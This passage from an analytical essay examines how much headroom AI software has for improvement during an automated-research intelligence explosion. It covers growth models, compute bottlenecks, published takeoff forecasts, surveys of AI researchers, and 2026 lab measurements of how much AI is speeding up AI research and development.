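In this example, progress stops accelerating after six doublings, when software is still 30 doublings below the ceiling. By then, progress is only 14% faster than at the start. Almost all of the speed comes from the initial eightfold boost, and very little from AI accelerating its own improvement. The total gain is still enormous, because steady, fast progress adds up quickly.

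Under this rule, r falls to 1 after software has covered a share 1 − 1/r₀ of the distance to the ceiling, where r₀ is the starting value of r. That share is a sixth if r₀ is 1.2 and 58% if r₀ is 2.4. In the second case, the acceleration lasts for 21 doublings and makes progress more than five times as fast as at the start. If r instead stayed at 1.2 for the first 30 doublings and fell only near the ceiling, progress would become nearly three times as fast as at the start.

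Progress can still be rapid for a while when r is below 1. In one of Forethought's examples, r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. Each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but software still improves about 30-fold within a year.

The growth model also assumes that better software immediately produces better researchers, but someone has to train the next model first. Chan and colleagues note that a training run can take three months or more. Ord calls the time each pass through the feedback loop takes the generation time, and doubts that it can shrink towards zero. If every loop brings the same percentage gain and the generation time reaches a minimum, growth stops accelerating and continues at a fast but constant percentage rate until it nears a ceiling.

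Davidson and Houlden tested a version in which training time must halve whenever the pace of progress doubles. Developers then use roughly one doubling in six to shorten training instead of improving AI, and the results hardly change. But this version assumes that training times can keep shrinking for as long as progress speeds up, which Ord doubts.

### Growth models with partial automation

Some growth models fall between the apple-picking model and full automation, with AI improving only part of the work. Cunningham and colleagues show how this can cause a temporary "growth spurt". Suppose training consists of two necessary processes that each use 50 units of compute, and AI can improve only one. If AI makes that process 100 times as efficient, the total falls from 100 units to 50.5, so training becomes less than twice as efficient. Even if that process used no compute, training would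 still need 50 units.

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), better technology has two separate effects. It lets the same chips do more research, and it reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. The model treats tasks as complements, so doing more of one cannot fully make up for a shortage of another. With a fixed number of people, the gains from using chips more efficiently would therefore reach a limit. Acceleration could continue only if AI also kept taking over human tasks.

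In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) conclude that such bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. Their model also includes research in other sectors and the extra research that a richer economy can pay for, so it produces explosive growth more easily than a model with only software feedback.

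### Where overlooked ideas enter

In the apple-picking model, overlooked ideas are the apples that agents pick in the first jump. The growth model describes the state of software with a single number, which can be the same whether people have overlooked many easy ideas or found them all. There are several ways to add overlooked ideas to the growth model.

One is a jump in S. Suppose overlooked ideas quickly improve software by half an order of magnitude, the middle case, and the AI workforce also grows about threefold. If using up these ideas made no other idea harder to find, research would become 41% faster. If they came from the same stock as all other ideas, it would become only 6% faster. A one-time gain can therefore speed up later research, but perhaps not by much.

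Overlooked ideas can also raise r for a time, because an hour of research achieves more while easy ideas are plentiful. If r were 2.4 until the overlooked ideas ran out, then, ignoring the ceiling, progress in the middle case would be 22% faster by that point, compared with 6% if r had been 1.2 throughout. In the high case, a 1,000-fold gain, progress would be more than three times as fast, compared with 1.4 times as fast with r at 1.2. Overlooked ideas can therefore set off a large acceleration only if there are far more of them than in the middle case.

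Weaker AI may also use up these gains before full automation arrives. Davidson and Houlden give the example of an AI that could speed up software progress 30-fold, but arrives after earlier systems have already sped it up tenfold and found the easy ideas. This is one reason they lowered their estimate of the initial boost. Their model gives a 15-fold boost for the same workforce as in Forethought's survey, with 30 copies of each researcher thinking 30 times as fast. Other methods mostly give between 5 and 28, but Davidson and Houlden use a middle value of 8.

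They also tried a version in which AI's contribution builds up over five years. It starts with r at 1.7 instead of 1.2, because the easy ideas are still available, and places the ceiling three orders of magnitude further away. The acceleration is more dramatic, probably because these starting values are more favourable.

Weaker AI has begun taking the easy gains. Claude Fable 5 has already closed most of the gap to the human record on the speedrun's optimiser track. If this continues across AI development, much of the jump may be spread over several years and look like ordinary progress.

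By Little's law, finding ideas sooner produces a one-time gain rather than a lasting acceleration. Suppose automated researchers reduce the middle case's average wait from three years to three months. The stock of ideas that people would eventually find falls from 0.75 orders of magnitude to 0.06, and the field gains the difference, a factor of about five. After that, progress returns to 0.25 orders of magnitude a year, because nobody can find ideas faster than they become possible. For a lasting acceleration, automated researchers would also have to make new ideas possible sooner, for example by developing new theories or finding changes as large as the Transformer.

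### How far thought can replace experiments

Even a very large AI workforce needs chips to test its ideas. Davidson and Houlden model research input with the Cobb-Douglas function L^α × C^(1−α). In this function, when computing power (C) is fixed, each extra researcher (L) adds less than the last, but more researchers can always make progress faster.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) compares this with a more general formula:

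pace = (½ × C^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Today's pace, labour and computing power are all set to 1. When ρ is 0, the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas. When ρ is negative, labour and computing power are complements, and no amount of labour can raise the pace above a fixed maximum. Ignoring duplicated work, the formula gives these results:

| ρ | Pace with 900× the labour | Pace with 1,000,000× | Maximum pace |
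|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Cobb-Douglas) | 30× | 1,000× | none |
| −0.1 | 17× | 109× | 1,024× |
| −0.2 | 10× | 24× | 32× |
| −0.4 | 4.8× | 5.6× | 5.7× |

Estimates of ρ for other industries run from about −1.2 to −0.15. Epoch AI has cited an estimate for American manufacturing equivalent to −0.4. Under the formula, at that value, the first 900-fold increase in labour would take progress most of the way to its maximum, leaving almost no room for further acceleration.

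Forethought expects ρ to be between −0.2 and 0 for AI research. It argues that the industrial estimates come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, while an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. The estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, but not of making workers smarter or faster. Over longer periods, firms reorganise to make better use of abundant labour, so the bottleneck weakens.

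These are good reasons to distrust the industrial estimates, but they don't establish a value for AI. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate one directly. They collected 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, and used it to estimate how much more computing power per employee a company used when wages rose relative to the price of chips. A large increase would suggest that computing power and labour can easily replace each other.

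They expressed the answer as the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). It is 1 for a Cobb-Douglas function, higher when the inputs replace each other easily and lower when they are complements. Their main estimate was 2.58, which would mean that computing power is hardly a bottleneck.

When they then assumed that progress depends on the number of experiments close in size to the largest models, the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra thought achieves nothing without extra experiments.

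Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments a company could run, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate falls from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the Cobb-Douglas value of 1, when they calculate chip prices differently.

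Whitfill and Wu also show that if σ is below 1, explosive growth with fixed computing power would require ideas to become easier to find as software improves, which they consider fairly implausible. But that result concerns unlimited growth. At ρ = −0.1, where σ is about 0.91, a million-fold increase in labour would still make progress about 100 times as fast.

Better software can also let a company run more experiments on the same chips. If training becomes twice as efficient, the company can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. The usual objection is that the experiments that matter must be nearly as large as the best models. Because those models also grow, the company can't run any more of these experiments than before. Forethought answers that the number of such experiments has fallen greatly over the past ten years without slowing progress.

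That answer is weaker if growing compute kept efficiency rising through scale-dependent innovations, which Epoch AI considers a computing bottleneck.

Small experiments are useful if researchers can use them to predict the results of large ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. But Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed improvement in prediction doesn't change the conditions for an intelligence explosion. A company that learns to predict from experiments a thousandth of the size gets a one-time, thousandfold increase in the number of useful tests it can run. To keep accelerating, its researchers would have to keep getting better at prediction.

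They may do so for a while, since the models in Jaffe and Sherburn's tests have quickly become more efficient at using computing power for experiments. If large experiments benefited as much, Claude Opus 5.5's 2.3-fold advantage over human experts would raise the maximum pace at ρ = −0.4 from 5.7 to 13 times today's pace. But those tests used only small experiments, and Josephson considers it a key question in the debate whether the important algorithmic advances carry over from small models to large ones.

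In interviews for the *AI 2027* scenario, AI researchers guessed that having a tenth as much computing power would slow them down by only 40%. That suggests a mild bottleneck near today's conditions, but it is weak evidence about a company with a million times as much labour. Ho and Whitfill propose a more useful, direct test: give research teams randomly chosen computing budgets and compare their progress. A company with automated researchers could also randomly vary the amount of labour while keeping the number of chips fixed, to measure how much the extra labour achieves.

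## What takeoff forecasts assume about headroom

Published forecasts of takeoff speed range from a brief burst of progress to a decade of progress within a year. Forecasters disagree more about r, the returns to research, and the degree to which experiment compute limits progress than about how much headroom remains.

| Forecast | Headroom | Early gains | r | Compute for experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
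| Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | 6–16 OOMs after full automation | Software progress 2–32× as fast | 0.4–3.6, middle 1.2 | Fixed, slows progress but never stops it |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | Enters only indirectly | 5× from superhuman coders, 417× from superhuman researchers | Plays a small role | Included in the speed-ups |
| Chan and colleagues, 2026 | Uncertain | None, starts at today's pace | 1.2–1.9 | Left out of the calculation |
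| Erdil and Barnett, 2025 | Doubt an explosion would last beyond 1 OOM | – | – | – |
| Ho for Epoch AI, 2026 | No figure | – | Past estimates too high | Probably a strong limit |

In a paper for Forethought, Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that AI will compress at least three years of progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it will compress at least ten. They also estimate about a 40% chance that three years of progress would take only four months. A year of progress means about a tenfold increase in effective compute, which is the recent annual pace. They assume that software supplied half of that progress and hold hardware fixed, so three years of progress would take six years' worth of software improvement. To get these estimates, they ran their growth model many times with inputs drawn at random from the ranges in the table.

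*AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025, forecasts a faster takeoff. Davidson and Houlden's model gives roughly a 20% chance of an explosion faster than the scenario's median. The scenario relies less on r and more on estimates of how long people would take to build superhuman AI without AI's help and how much AI would shorten that time. A low ceiling would matter in this method only if software reached it before AI became superhuman.

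Chan and colleagues calculate that progress would be ten times as fast after about a year and a half if r stayed at recent estimates and nothing else limited progress. The evidence for r is thin. In two of the three subfields they use, the 90% interval for r includes values below 1, at which progress would slow down.

Chan and colleagues' explosion also needs much less headroom than Davidson and Houlden's, though the values of r are similar. On Chan and colleagues' average figures, doubling the research workforce makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Davidson and Houlden assume only 1.23 times, because researchers duplicate one another's work and need compute. With the same r, software has to double 8.5 times before progress is ten times as fast under the first assumption, and about 40 times under the second. The forecast can therefore depend as much on how well researchers work in parallel as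 on how much headroom exists.

Older estimates of r assumed that software became three times as efficient each year. In an essay for Epoch AI, Ho now thinks the figure is about ten, which would raise r several-fold. But much of that progress, which is attributed to researchers in existing models, may have come from increasing training compute, which would lower r. He finds a software intelligence explosion less likely than he used to, though still possible, and gives about a 15% chance to five OOMs of software progress in a year. Ryan Greenblatt's median is 5 to 6 OOMs in the first year after full automation, so he gives that outcome at least even odds. The two could disagree this much even if they agreed on the ceiling, because five OOMs is below even the lowest ceiling in Davidson and Houlden's range.

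Forecasters also disagree about how much AI progress depends on compute for experiments. One way to compare their views is to ask how much faster AI would have to make every researcher at a company think and work for overall AI progress to double. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses about five times. It reads the later timelines model from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, as implying about eight. Davidson and Houlden's equation gives nine, if hardware keeps supplying half of all progress at its old rate. Anthropic's estimate was roughly ten times the productivity gain it had observed, or about 40. If Anthropic is right, even a large stock of good ideas would do little to speed up progress without more chips.

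### What changes when only the ceiling moves

Davidson and Houlden published simulations that change one input at a time, and their formulas are easy to run with other values. The table uses their middle values for every input except the ceiling and r, so full automation initially makes software progress eight times as fast. The results show how many years of AI progress occur in the first year.

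| Distance to the ceiling | r = 0.6 | r = 1.2 | r = 2.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 OOMs | 1.4 years | 3.4 years | 5.8 years |
| 11 OOMs | 1.5 years | 4.4 years | 10.3 years |
| 16 OOMs | 1.5 years | 5.2 years | 14.7 years |

(Here a year of AI progress is one OOM of effective compute, which the simulations count as eight doublings of software. An 11-OOM ceiling is therefore 88 doublings away. The simplified example that put it 36 doublings away made progress slow down sooner.)

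If r is 0.6, raising the ceiling from 6 to 16 orders of magnitude (OOMs) adds only about a month of progress, because software never gets near either ceiling. If r is 2.4, AI uses up nearly all of the headroom within the year, so the amount of progress depends almost entirely on the ceiling. Ten years of progress in one year requires both a high r and a ceiling at least 10 OOMs away, so Davidson and Houlden think it is unlikely. Three years of progress in one year is possible under any of these ceilings if r is at least 1.2.

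The initial speed-up matters more than the ceiling when r is 1.2. With the ceiling at 11 orders of magnitude, a twofold initial speed-up gives 1.1 years of progress in the first year, and a 32-fold one gives 6.7.

The ceiling matters least at the beginning. With r at 1.2, the first four months produce about 1.5 years of progress if the ceiling is 6 OOMs away and 1.6 years if it is 16 OOMs away. Someone watching the start of an explosion could learn a good deal about r and the initial speed-up, but almost nothing about how much progress the explosion would eventually produce.

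All these results assume that r falls steadily on the way to the ceiling. If r instead collapsed after one order of magnitude, the ceiling would hardly matter.

### Why a few quick gains could matter

Even one order of magnitude of software progress could be disruptive if it came quickly. With Davidson and Houlden's middle values, AI would make the first year's worth of progress in about 12 weeks. If software progress then stopped, people would still have nine months less to prepare for the resulting systems.

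For a sense of scale, Davidson and Houlden note that three years separated GPT-2 from ChatGPT, and another three separated ChatGPT from OpenAI's reasoning model o3. They also cite Greenblatt's estimate of what a millionfold increase in effective compute might bring: a thousand times as many copies of an AI researcher, each significantly more capable and thinking four times as fast. A company that began with 30,000 expert-level AI researchers would end up with 30 million better ones. A millionfold increase is within Davidson and Houlden's range for the ceiling, but it far exceeds the half an order of magnitude of reachable gains in the middle case estimated earlier, which would equal about six months of recent progress.

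Some defences take a long time to put in place however good the software is. Chan and colleagues note that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people must manufacture, distribute and administer a vaccine. They also worry that a state could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one. A temporary burst of progress might be enough if it came while rivals were a few months behind.

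Progress might also stay fast without an explosion. Davidson's *Speed-up calculator* considers a company that has automated its research, has an r below 1 and keeps adding chips at the usual rate. AI still improves the software that runs it, and this feedback multiplies the speed of software progress by 1/(1 − r), which is 2 if r is 0.5 and 4 if r is 0.75. The number of AI researchers also grows with the number of chips, faster than companies can hire people. Davidson's quick best guess is that software progress would be 3.3 times as fast and AI progress as a whole 2.1 times as fast. This speed-up could last until software neared its ceiling or the company stopped adding chips, so its duration would depend partly on headroom.

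### What AI researchers expect

Two interview studies asked AI researchers about automated research, but both had small samples and neither asked directly how much room for improvement remains.

In the March 2024 interviews that Forethought later published, the five researchers also estimated how long various amounts of progress would take with 30 fast digital copies of every employee.

| Researcher | About 3 years of progress would take | 10 years or more would take |
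|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 years | 4–5 years for 10 years' worth, 10 years for 30 |
| 2 | 1.5 years (for 5 years' worth) | – |
| 3 | – | 3 years (for 60 years' worth) |
| 4 | 0.3 years | 3–4 years for 10 years' worth |
| 5 | 1 year | 1–2 years for 10 years' worth |

Researcher 4 expected the first three years of progress to arrive ten times as fast as usual, but ten years of progress to arrive only about three times as fast. That would make sense if AI quickly found a limited stock of easy gains. Researchers 1 and 5 expected the average speed-up to grow over longer periods. These are rough guesses and the differences between them are small, so neither pattern is strong evidence.

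They disagreed even more about experiments. Researcher 3 thought that running experiments at smaller scales whenever possible would make them ten times as fast, while Researcher 1 expected a 5% gain. Researcher 1 presumably thinks either that small experiments are a poor guide to large models or that companies already use them well.

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four used to, nine were in academia, and five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. Twenty named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent AI risks, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. But 16 doubted explosive growth for technical reasons. Eleven mentioned compute as a possible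 constraint, and five mentioned data.

Most researchers at frontier companies saw a fairly clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. This could be because company researchers have better information. It could also be because people who believe in rapid progress tend to join these companies, which have commercial reasons to encourage that belief.

Fifteen of the 25 distinguished carrying out research from coming up with ideas, and often expected the latter to be harder to automate. One PhD student thought that current models could brainstorm "simple, low-hanging-fruit kind of ideas" but not ideas that change the direction of a field. If so, AI would use up the easy gains and then depend on people for the next large change, as in the apple-picking model.

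The sample is not representative. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and interviewed 25, ten of whom they found through personal contacts and recommendations. Only one person developed the categories for the answers. The interviews also took place before most of the automation that AI companies reported in 2026.

### What the laboratories have measured

In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published figures on how much of their research AI was doing. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Experiments per active experimenter were at their highest since tracking began in January 2025, although the company also had much more compute by August. People still made the main decisions. High-level planning was a tiny share of what agents wrote, and more than half of the agents'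 successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed human intervention.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* tracks how much research AI performs, how well people oversee it, and how the company divides its compute. Chan and colleagues report that the share of research and development work AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August.

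Neither figure measures how much faster AI is improving. If AI took over 26% of a fixed set of tasks and people did the rest at their old speed, the work would take 74% as long, a speed-up of only 1.35 times. The true speed-up could be larger, because AI also helps with the other tasks, or smaller, if researchers had to wait for chips. OpenAI expects overall progress to grow more slowly than its activity figures.

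The trend in a company's capabilities is more informative, but it can also be misleading. If ideas are getting harder to find, progress could stay at its old pace even if AI is contributing a great deal.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the most direct evidence of acceleration. METR staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

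METR's main estimate of 1.9 comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. The difference may be because the index had understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do.

The choice of baseline can change such estimates greatly. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that Anthropic's figures from the spring gave a speed-up of 1.86 times if the faster trend began with Claude Opus 4.5, but 4.28 times if it began with the next version, Opus 4.6. The second figure depends heavily on one unusually strong model, Claude Mythos Preview.

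*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, and it found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

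In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI [recursive self-improvement] in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that a twofold speed-up puts Anthropic several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline. That speed-up is also already at the bottom of the range that Davidson and Houlden expected for software after full automation, although AI still does only part of the research. This counts against forecasts of a very small early speed-up. It is much weaker evidence about Erdil and Barnett's view, because an explosion that ended after one order of magnitude could begin the same way.

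### Signs of large or small headroom

As a rough conversion, if a normal year of progress is worth one OOM of effective compute, doubling the pace, as in Anthropic's acceleration, would add another OOM a year, and AI's 80% share of that would be 0.8 OOM. At METR's lower estimate of 1.4 times the normal pace, AI's share would be about 0.3 OOM a year. At those rates, AI would produce the middle case's half an OOM in about 8 to 19 months.

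Some of this acceleration comes from AI helping people carry out research they would have done anyway. But if overlooked ideas are also an important source and the stock of them is as small as in the middle case, some of the acceleration should fade by around 2028. If the pace holds or rises after that without faster growth in compute, either the stock is larger or AI is making new ideas possible.

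Other observations would also help to tell large from small remaining headroom.

| What to watch | Sign of large headroom | Sign of small headroom |
|---|---|---|
| A better model takes over a problem on which older agents have stalled | Large gains resume each time | Each new model adds less |
| A company adds chips to a stalled project | Gains resume | Little changes |
| Developers test ideas from small runs in frontier models | Most of the gain remains | Most of it disappears |
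| Automated researchers report their largest discoveries | Occasional gains of several-fold | Only gains of a few per cent |

Adding chips to a stalled project is especially useful because it distinguishes a shortage of ideas from a shortage of tests. OpenAI came close to running the reverse of this experiment in August, when new security rules cut the chips allocated to one class of models by 59% in a week. Researchers moved to other models so quickly that OpenAI's total use of chips for this kind of training hardly changed. They evidently had plenty of other experiments waiting, which suggests they were short of chips more than things to try, though it doesn't show that the waiting experiments were any good.

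Small gains from today's agents would be weaker evidence of low headroom than small gains from several generations of better agents, because a weak agent can stop making progress while much headroom remains. Large gains are easier to interpret. If an automated researcher made a frontier model ten times as efficient to train without adding chips, there must have been at least one order of magnitude of headroom.
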